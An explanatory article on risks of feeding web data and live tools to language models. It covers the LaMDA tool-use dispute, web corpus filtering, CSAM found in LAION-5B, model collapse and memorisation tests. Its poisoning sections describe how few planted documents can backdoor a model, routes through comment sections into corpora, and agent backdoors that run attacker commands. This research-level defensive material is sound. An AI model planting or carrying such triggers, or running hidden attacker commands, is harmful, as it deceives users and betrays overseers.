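# Risks of connecting language models to web-scale data and live tools

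## What it means to connect a dialogue model to the web, and the 2022 dispute over LaMDA

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A dialogue model is a language model adapted for conversation, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Information from the web can reach a dialogue model in three ways. Developers can train it on text collected from the web. They can let it run searches and use other live services while it works. They can also change it after release, by training it further or giving it somewhere to store notes. The three look much alike to users, because in each case the system produces information it did not seem to have before, but they leave different traces and fail in different ways. A 2022 dispute over a Google chatbot shows how easily people confuse them.

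### Lemoine's charge

The chatbot was LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). In June 2022 Google put Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had tested LaMDA for bias, on leave. He then explained his views in an interview with Wired, as Lodewick reported in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (2022). Lemoine is best known for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, a claim Google called "wholly unfounded" in a statement printed in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. His account of how Google had built the system is more relevant here, though it drew less attention.

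Lemoine said that Google had connected its other products to LaMDA and that the system kept learning while people talked to it. *Lamda is not an LLM*, a reader's summary of the Wired interview on the forum LessWrong, described a language model that had full access to query Google Search, Books and Maps and was "retrained in real-time" by AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft. On a Mind Matters News podcast, *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), Lemoine himself gave a similar list of the web indexer, the software that interprets scenes in YouTube videos and the route navigation in Maps, all joined behind a language model. He also said that LaMDA's training never stops, and called it an online learning system, meaning one that adjusts itself as each new piece of data arrives.

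In Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), a re-release of the same talk, he also described a carefully controlled experiment as one that changes only a single variable. He was talking about the Turing test, but he had tested LaMDA for bias in a similar way, changing the age or ethnicity of a man who asks a bank for a loan and keeping the rest of the story the same. Whether or not he was right about LaMDA, connecting a model to search, maps, books and video all at once would fail this standard, because if the model's behaviour changed, nobody could tell which connection had caused it.

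### Weights, checkpoints and context

Checking the charge takes some vocabulary. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of models, the largest with 137 billion weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets and that hold what it has learned. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the Google team trained the model to predict the next piece of text in a corpus of 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web documents. That kept 1,024 chips busy for about 58 days. Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model behaves. For LaMDA it drew on conversations that paid workers had rated or corrected, and it took 64 chips 36 hours. Counting every chip alike, that is about one six-hundredth of the computing time of pretraining, but it is still a day and a half of dedicated work. (A very small update to the weights can run much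 faster, so these figures alone do not refute Lemoine.)

Robert Marks, the podcast's host, asked Lemoine what would happen if someone copied LaMDA onto a second computer. Lemoine answered that the copies would start out very similar and then drift apart as they had separate experiences, because training never stops. If the weights are frozen, however, the weights in two copies of a checkpoint, a version saved at one moment, stay identical whatever people type into them. The copies' replies may still differ, because LaMDA selects words partly at random and no two conversations are the same.

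The context also shapes a reply. It is the text a model is given for one task, including the conversation so far and any search results, and it can change behaviour a great deal. Thoppilan and colleagues placed a single greeting in LaMDA's context, introducing the speaker as Mount Everest, and raters judged 91% of the messages that followed to be in character. A few lines about songs turned the same weights into a music recommender. As Mount Everest, LaMDA sometimes slipped into talking about itself in the third person, which the researchers attributed to training data that consists mostly of people speaking as people.

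Reading text in context does not change a model's weights. Ladish, in *Are Large Language Models like laMDA sentient?*, listed this among the facts that popular reporting often missed, noting that running a model is different from training it and that the model has no long-term memory while it runs.

### What LaMDA's toolset did

LaMDA did have live connections. Thoppilan and colleagues gave it an information retrieval system, a calculator and a translator. Retrieval means fetching documents or facts from a search engine or database and placing them in the model's context. Each tool took a string and returned a list of strings, and the retrieval system could also return snippets from the open web with their URLs.

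In the LaMDA paper's worked example, a user asks about the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal. The model first drafts an answer from its weights, giving his age as 31. It then generates a line starting with TS, for toolset, followed by a query about Nadal's age. This is a tool call, a structured output by which a model makes other software act. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, recognises the TS and sends the query to the toolset, which tries it on all three tools. The calculator cannot parse the query and returns nothing, while the retrieval system returns 35. The scaffold adds that result to the context, next to the draft and the query, and the model generates again. If the new output starts with User, it goes to the user, with the age corrected to 35. If it starts with TS, another lookup follows.

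*LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, briefly describes the same process, in which search results go back to the model as input and the model produces either a response or another search. A model that repeatedly calls tools and uses the results to choose its next step is an agent. LaMDA was a very limited agent because the scaffold stopped the loop after a set number of queries, four in the published example, and none of the three tools could send a message or change a file.

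In another example from the paper, a user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft reply said that she had inspired Miró, although he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The model ran two searches, which found nothing to support the claim, and its final reply instead mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arrangement, with a link. In the documented system, such searches supplied text for the reply but did not change the model's weights, which would be the same in the next conversation. Users do not normally see the draft or the queries, so someone who saw only the final reply, or who watched Nadal's age change from one day to the next, could reasonably conclude that the model had just learned something.

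The Google team noted that some facts change over time, and that other researchers had proposed "dynamic or incremental training" to keep up with them. But the team doubted that anyone could gather enough training data, or build a model with enough capacity, to cover everything a user might ask about. Instead, they used post-training to teach LaMDA to look up changing facts. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) similarly describes LaMDA's toolset as a way to reach information that the neural network does not itself encode.

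To measure groundedness, the team took the responses that made claims about the outside world and calculated the share whose claims known sources supported. For the largest model, this was 57.9% after pretraining, 67.9% after post-training for quality and safety, and 73.2% once the model had also learned to use the toolset. Roughly two thirds of the gain therefore came before LaMDA could look anything up. The last step had a larger effect on a related measure, the share of all responses that carry supported information, which rose from 50.5% to 62.3%. Reporting results stage by stage partly meets the standard Lemoine had in mind, of changing one thing at a time, but the last step combines new training with access to three tools, and the figures do not separate their effects.

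LaMDA had access to tools but did not always use them sensibly. When asked how many apples remain if someone has 184,624 and gives away 18,371, it answered six instead of 166,253 and added a link to a question on a homework site.

### How far the paper settles the dispute

A commenter in *Lamda is not an LLM* who said they worked with LaMDA called Lemoine unreliable on this point and wrote that the published material directly refutes him. They could not say much beyond what Google had published, and a forum comment is weak evidence of inside knowledge, but the paper supports them on the main point. It describes no retraining during a conversation and doesn't mention AlphaStar. When another reader asked whether LaMDA updated in real time, people based their replies on the paper, and one said that retraining mid-conversation seems to go well beyond anything it documents.

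In its statement to Engadget, Google rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient and pointed to the research paper, but it did not address live updating.

The paper leaves some room for Lemoine's account. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that theirs was not the final version of LaMDA and described it as a recipe for making "LaMDAs", and Lemoine said he interviewed the later LaMDA 2. In 2023 he told Futurism, a technology news site, that the most sophisticated system he had used at Google worked with images and sounds and could reach Google Books and essentially every other back end the company had. Google may well have built such a system internally, and a paper from January 2022 cannot rule it out. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought that even the published LaMDA probably fetched live web pages, since the paper stresses working web addresses and never mentions a stored copy of the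 web.

But evidence that LaMDA was connected to a back end is not evidence that its weights were being updated. A system could query every Google product without changing its weights. The only evidence for continuous training is Lemoine's word, and he told Futurism that he was never directly on the team that built LaMDA. Part of his account may have come from the chatbot. He said on the podcast that LaMDA considers AlphaStar its father, which had come up in one conversation, and a model's generated text about its own construction is poor evidence of how engineers built it.

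His description of his job suggests a more ordinary explanation. He would note biased answers and pass them to the developers so that they could retrain the model. Retraining changes the weights, but people do it between conversations, and each round produces a new checkpoint. Someone who used the system for months would see it change repeatedly and might well describe the training as never stopping.

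### One question, three systems

The thread on LaMDA also quotes an example from the paper in which a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. LaMDA's first draft gave 1887 as the construction date, which is half right, since work began that year but the tower opened in 1889. The same question can be put to three simplified systems.

The first system has only its weights. It processes the question, generates "1887" and stops. The date comes from patterns that pretraining left in those billions of weights, and the system has nothing to check it against.

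The second can search. It generates a tool call, the scaffold fetches a passage that gives both dates, and the model uses the passage to write a better answer. If the passage is wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too, even though it has a citation.

The third system searches and then writes a line to a file: "Eiffel Tower: begun 1887, opened 1889." This is persistent memory, meaning notes or files that a system keeps between tasks and reads back into the context. The system can answer the same question next week without searching, but if it wrote down a mistake, it would repeat the mistake. The published LaMDA had no persistent memory.

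| System | What has changed afterwards | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from its weights | Nothing lasting; the exchange sits in the context until the conversation ends | The developer holds the weights, but no single entry in them reads "Eiffel Tower, 1887"; outsiders can only ask questions | To change the answer for good, the developer must train the model again or return to a checkpoint without the error |
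| Searches | The context holds the query and the passage; the weights are the same | The operator, through its logs; the user, if the product shows sources | Start a new conversation; to stop a repeat, correct the page or drop it from the search index |
| Searches and stores | A note now exists outside the weights, and later tasks may read it | Anyone with access to the notes, which may or may not include the user | Delete or correct the note, along with anything the system has since written from it |

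In principle, a tester can tell the cases apart by opening a new conversation, turning off search, clearing the memory and asking the question again several times, because replies vary randomly. If a system that used to answer 1887 now reliably gives both dates, somebody has changed the weights.

Information can also move from one row of the table to another. An operator may keep its logs and train the next model on them. A passage that was once only in the context can then end up in the weights, and deleting the note won't remove it from there. Lemoine told Futurism that today's conversations are the training data these systems will learn from tomorrow, which is a much weaker claim than saying that training never stops. Whether it is true of a given product depends on what the operator does with the logs.

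### The same connections in late 2026

In 2022, news that a chatbot was connected to a search engine could be mistaken for a leak from a secret laboratory, but by late 2026 such a connection is a selling point. Google's NotebookLM, available on the web and as a phone app, is built around retrieval and answers questions from documents that users supply.

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in March 2023, running on a version of LaMDA. It later moved the chatbot to PaLM 2 and then to the Gemini family of models, and renamed it Gemini in 2024. The chatbot now works in 80 languages, and Google released several new Gemini models during 2026, including Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Someone who has asked this chatbot the Eiffel Tower question every year since 2023 has therefore been asking several different models.

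## What enters a training corpus taken from the web

A dialogue model gets most of the information in its weights from pretraining, and most of that information comes from web pages. Developers collect far more pages than they use, and their choices about what to discard shape what the model learns.

Many companies treat these choices as trade secrets, so the clearest information comes from groups that publish their corpora. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) documents Dolma 3, the corpus used to train a family of models from the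 Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

### From crawl to corpus

FineWeb and Dolma 3 both start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. FineWeb drew on 96 snapshots and Dolma 3 on 104, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Even the raw archive is incomplete, because many sites block automated crawlers.

The next step is text extraction. A web page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and software has to separate the article from the menus and other clutter. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus. They trained small models that differed only in their data, and those trained on text from a more careful extraction tool scored higher on benchmarks. The team tested later steps the same way, training more than 70 models in all.

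Rule-based filters then throw out whole pages. Dolma 3's developers dropped spam and adult sites on a blocklist, along with pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive. They used a small classifier to keep only pages in English. Even crude rules can work. C4's developers, working on an older corpus, kept only lines that ended in punctuation. When Penedo and colleagues tried that rule alone, it removed about 30% of the tokens but raised scores on their most informative test more than any other single C4 rule.

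Much of the remaining text is repeated. To find exact copies, software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near copies, FineWeb's developers used MinHash, which splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. The chance that a given fingerprint matches between two documents equals their similarity *s*, the share of all their distinct five-word runs that appear in both. The software treats two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That is almost certain for documents that are 90% alike, about 77% likely at 75%, and only about 5% likely at 50%, so the method usually removes lightly edited copies but misses thorough paraphrases.

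For Dolma 3's web pages, the numbers fell as follows.

| After this step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. That cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but barely improved the test models. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Presumably good pages stay online and appear in many crawls, while some junk appears only once. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately,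 which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores. This approach leaves some repetition in the corpus, which matters because models memorise repeated text more readily. Other developers leave in more repetition. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens that combines two filtered web corpora without removing the near-duplicates between them.

The last steps are quality scoring and mixing. Dolma 3's developers sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and scored each page with a classifier whose examples of good text were mainly explanatory answers and chatbot conversations. To choose the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predicted test performance from the mixture, and picked the one with the best predicted performance. That mixture gave heavy weight to science, mathematics and software. They also included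 the best pages more than once, up to seven times, and left out the worst.

The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of them, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. About one in 80 of the crawled web documents made it into the mix. The developers judged most of the steps that produced the mix by benchmark scores, and none of the steps checks whether a page is true.

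### What people have found inside

Personal data enters the corpus unless someone looks for it, and it is hard to decide which data to remove. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper was meant for publication. *Olmo 3* therefore describes a filter for PDFs that considers whether documents of that type are intended for the public. One language model flagged personal information on the first page, another identified the type of document, and a set of rules combined the results. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs, leaving 148 million. The paper lists no equivalent step for web pages, a much larger source.

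Web corpora also commonly contain copied test questions, which can make a model look more capable than it is. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023) searched several public corpora and found material from well-known benchmarks, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers wrote software to remove test questions from the data mix for the second training stage. They also set aside four benchmarks to run only when the models were ready for release.

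One problem with media corpora is that the people who made the material often don't know it is there. In 2024, Proof News reported that a widely used dataset contained subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos from more than 48,000 channels. Subtitles are plain text, so they look like any other document in a corpus.

The most serious audit examined LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION compiled the list, and developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media reported that he found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Until then, according to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had thought that some image generators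 could produce such pictures only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once, but complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day before publication. It then compared the fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million supplied by child protection organisations, which let it find suspect links without opening them. In August 2024, it removed the 2,236 links that matched and released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing private information about children, though it could confirm only some of them.

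LAION describes its count of 2,236 links as an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only images that the organisations already had on file, because a fingerprint list cannot identify a new image. The kind of list LAION used also misses a known image if someone resizes or re-saves it. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough, because its original filters had missed these images.

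Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that their developers withdraw them where feasible. Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). In 2024 its partner Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

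### AI-written text in the crawl

Dolma 3's crawl runs until two years after ChatGPT's release, so it must include pages that language models wrote. Estimates of how many vary widely. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the marketing firm Graphite, ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the newest ones as AI-written. Ahrefs, which sells search-engine tools, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI-written text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% seemed entirely AI-written. Both studies depend on detectors that make mistakes, and neither measures the share in a finished corpus. Filtering could lower that share by removing spam, or raise it if a quality classifier trained on chatbot conversations favours pages that read like them.

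Models trained on other models' output may get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

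Rare things disappear first because random samples are more likely to miss them. If a word makes up one in every million words of the original text, a random sample of a million words will miss it about 37% of the time. A model that learns only from that sample has no basis for producing the word. Each generation of models learns from a new sample, so the losses accumulate.

Critics replied that nobody throws away the human-written text each time they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple linear model, if each dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the datasets accumulate, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the total and adds only a hundredth as much error as the first. The total error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …,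 so it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much milder damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

The reply seems right about the extreme case. The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement, since archives such as Common Crawl keep old pages. But developers train on a selection of those pages, which can still lose rare material if AI-written pages crowd it out. AI-written text can also be useful for training. In the 100-billion-token mix for *Olmo 3*'s second training stage, sources labelled synthetic supply about 57% of the tokens. For one source, the developers generated 100 new problems, with solutions, for each of 7,500 existing mathematics problems, and in a trial this text raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 13 points.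 The developers chose that text and tested its effect, which nobody does for AI-written pages collected in a crawl.

### How much planted text it takes

Data poisoning means planting text in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Much of the research concerns backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its context. Researchers used to express the amount of planted text as a percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. That made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

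In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

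The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning them did not take more documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The 250 documents made models produce gibberish, which does not show that so few could plant a false belief or a harmful skill. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant. They also tested other behaviours in different set-ups. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, and they fine-tuned a finished assistant to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. When the researchers continued training the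 language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded in models of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights.

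### Whether planted text reaches the corpus

Souly and colleagues added poisoned text directly to the training data, but an outsider would have to get it through the whole data pipeline. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely text posted in public comment sections is to get through. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that a comment survives text extraction, and that the page then survives filtering.

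One study found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot. It replaced existing comments in the saved pages with test content, without posting anything on real sites. The test content survived text extraction in 71.9% of cases. The study then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of them, the language filters 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an estimate that test content would reach the corpus from about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

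That is less work than it sounds, because only about 6,400 of those pages would have a comment section. But the 3.4% is probably too high, because some comment sections require an account or block automated posting. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

A larger problem is that the estimate of 190,000 attempts combines two different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of gibberish, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words of normal English. Some developers now have language models rewrite text to produce extra training data, and Graf and colleagues also found that gibberish attacks do not survive this rewriting, while about two thirds of planted claims do. The estimate shows that many comments can get into a corpus, but not that 190,000 attempts would produce a working backdoor.

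Online adverts, which let outsiders place text on other people's pages, failed as a route into the training corpus. A browser usually loads adverts by running code after the page arrives. Common Crawl saves the page before that code runs, so the archive contains empty boxes where the adverts would be. Even when Graf and colleagues used a crawler that ran the code, the adverts' main content did not end up in the extracted text.

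### What is left after post-training

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments would change a model. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one rival over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement supporting the favoured rival than to the same statement with the names swapped.

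Poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised that figure from 52.5% to 71.5% in the largest model. After post-training on clean conversations, the figure was 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for a clean one. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through post-training, but the two largest kept less than 15%. The effect disappeared in the largest model when the planted text, like an ordinary comment, had no labels marking it as a question and an answer.

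Hu and colleagues found the reverse with their agent backdoor. They also poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a task produced the harmful command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. An artificial trigger that an attacker would have to place in the agent's context was much less effective, reaching 10.5% in the largest model.

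The two results are compatible if post-training mostly corrects behaviour that comes up during that training. Training on conversations affects how a model answers ordinary questions, probably including questions about aircraft makers. If a trigger never appears in the clean data, the model gets no practice with it, so the association can survive unchanged. The two results also use different measures. One success in 32 attempts is a generous standard, though arguably a realistic one for an agent that many people use. Neither team tested a model close to the size of the leading ones, so it is unclear which trend would continue.

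### A fixed number or a share?

Graf and colleagues varied the share of poison in the training data, but their results before post-training fit the absolute amount of poison better. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so a dose of 0.01% was about 260,000 tokens for the 65-million-weight model, and a dose of 0.001% was about 280,000 tokens for the 709-million-weight model. These doses had similar effects, at 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, even though the shares differed tenfold.

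Fine-tuning experiments mostly suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to teach a model to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where poison made up nearly half of the data. Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to train a model to answer someone called Michael in German while answering others normally. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the model did this at most 4% of the time. When mixed with 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough, but 400 were not. Perhaps the model needs ordinary examples to learn that Michael is the exception. With the fewest poisoned examples, however, adding too much clean data weakened the effect again, so their number alone doesn't determine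 whether the attack works.

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 may help explain this. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model with a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly. It calculates how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must shift the input, when a share π of the data is poisoned. As π shrinks, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the model can only reweight fixed features of its input, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger. If the clean data grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

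Experiments with small image datasets supported this. The theory predicts that clean data dilutes poison slowly, but Souly and colleagues observed even less dilution than that. It is also not obvious how strong a trigger made of words would be.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage instead of backdoors, measuring how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises as the poisoned share ε of the training data increases. If training responded smoothly to poison, the damage should grow as ε², so halving the share would cut it to a quarter. In their language models, the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

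They explain this with a simplified model in which some examples carry far more information than others. The result depends on how much clean data there is for each thing to be learned. A single poisoned example can overwhelm the clean ones when they are scarce, but they outweigh it when they are plentiful. For one typical setting of the simplified model, cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold in the first case but a hundredfold in the second.

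Neither paper derives a constant number, but together they suggest when one might be enough. A rare trigger has no clean examples to compete with, so enlarging the corpus adds nothing that would correct it. Poison meant to lower a model's general quality, or to change an answer that thousands of honest pages discuss, has to compete with clean text, so its share of the corpus should matter more. The Boeing results don't fit this explanation well, because clean text about both companies is plentiful, yet the number of planted tokens still seemed to matter more than their share, at least until post-training.

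### Propaganda written for models

Some people already appear to be publishing web pages to influence language models for political ends. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's intended audience was language models and called the practice "LLM grooming". In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

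Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put their own questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of those references were in answers to questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. On this view, the chatbots referred to Pravda sites because they found little else, which could happen without anyone manipulating them. Some of the difference from NewsGuard's results comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard used claims that it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts were leading.

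Neither study measured the effect of training, either. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has probably just retrieved it, in which case the page was in its context and may never have affected its weights. To show an effect on the weights, researchers would have to turn off search or, better, compare models trained with and without the network's articles, and neither study did this. The network publishes so many pages that some may well have entered training corpora, but the evidence that they changed what models learned is weak.

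### Defences and their limits

Removing duplicates stops the simplest campaigns, in which someone posts identical pages many times. It does little against a short comment posted on thousands of different pages, because each page is mostly original. Adding a deduplication step did not change Graf and colleagues' estimate. They suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, trust pages less if anyone can post on them, and compare snapshots to see what has been added. Website owners could also require accounts. Removing comments would discard a good deal of ordinary human writing, and these measures would not stop an attacker who owns the website.

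Filters that look for suspicious formats have a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues compared fake chat transcripts with ordinary-looking prose that only described the behaviour they wanted. The prose was usually better at producing that behaviour, and it has no special format for a filter to detect.

Testing the finished model doesn't reliably reveal a backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger. A defender who suspects a particular kind of trigger is in a better position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a defender could learn to recognise a trigger from about as many labelled examples as the attacker had used to plant it. This makes sense because if one model can learn a rule from data, another can too. But a developer who has no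 idea what the trigger is cannot supply the labels.

Another approach is to check what the model does without changing its weights. *SilentCall* puts a fast classifier in front of an agent's tool calls and sends the most suspicious ones to a second model to judge. On about 10,000 test calls, the system caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. It would not help with a planted opinion, which involves no tool call.

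Publishing a corpus helps both defenders and attackers. Thiel could audit LAION-5B because anyone could download it, while outsiders cannot download the private corpora behind most commercial models. Graf and colleagues could likewise run their test comments through Dolma 3's actual filters, but an attacker could do the same to write comments that pass.

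## What models memorise and how it is measured

Most of a corpus leaves only general patterns in a model's weights, but some passages are stored almost word for word. Memorisation means that a particular piece of training data is stored in the weights. Extraction means getting a model to output memorised data word for word or nearly so. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that memorisation is a fact about the model, while extraction is a fact about its outputs. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model can hold memorised text that nobody has managed to extract. Researchers cannot read passages directly from the weights, so they mostly measure memorisation by attempting extraction, and a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a passage was not memorised.

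A successful attempt to extract training data can also mislead, because the model may have produced the text without memorising it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training document that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that outputs all 31 digits may have memorised them or calculated them. A chatbot may also copy text from its context, which is not evidence of memorisation.

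### The 50-token test

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words of ordinary English, so an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Researchers usually run the test with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. This gives the same result every time, so each passage either passes or fails. But most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, and people can repeat a prompt.

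Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that the greedy test can miss memorised text. They prompted an open model, Pythia 12B, with the start of a passage from its training data. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row but ranked the next correct token second, so greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the original text. When the researchers instead sampled each token from the model's 40 most likely, the chance of reproducing the whole continuation was 16.2%.

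They therefore replaced the pass-or-fail test with the probability, *q*, that one sample reproduces the text exactly. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q* without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. For a text of 50 tokens, *q* is about 61% if each token has a probability of 99%, but only about 0.5% if each has a probability of 90%.

The chance that *n* independent samples all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To make that at least *p*, someone needs

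n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

samples. For *q* = 1% and *p* = 50%, this is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or 68.97, so it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of seeing the text. A 90% chance takes 230.

The measured rate of memorisation can vary widely with how the model generates text and how many attempts are allowed. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a public collection in Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, the version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of them. With random sampling and as many attempts as needed, the figure rose to 9.04%. But when a text counted only if it was 99.9% certain to appear at least once, random sampling needed more than 169 attempts per text to match the greedy result.

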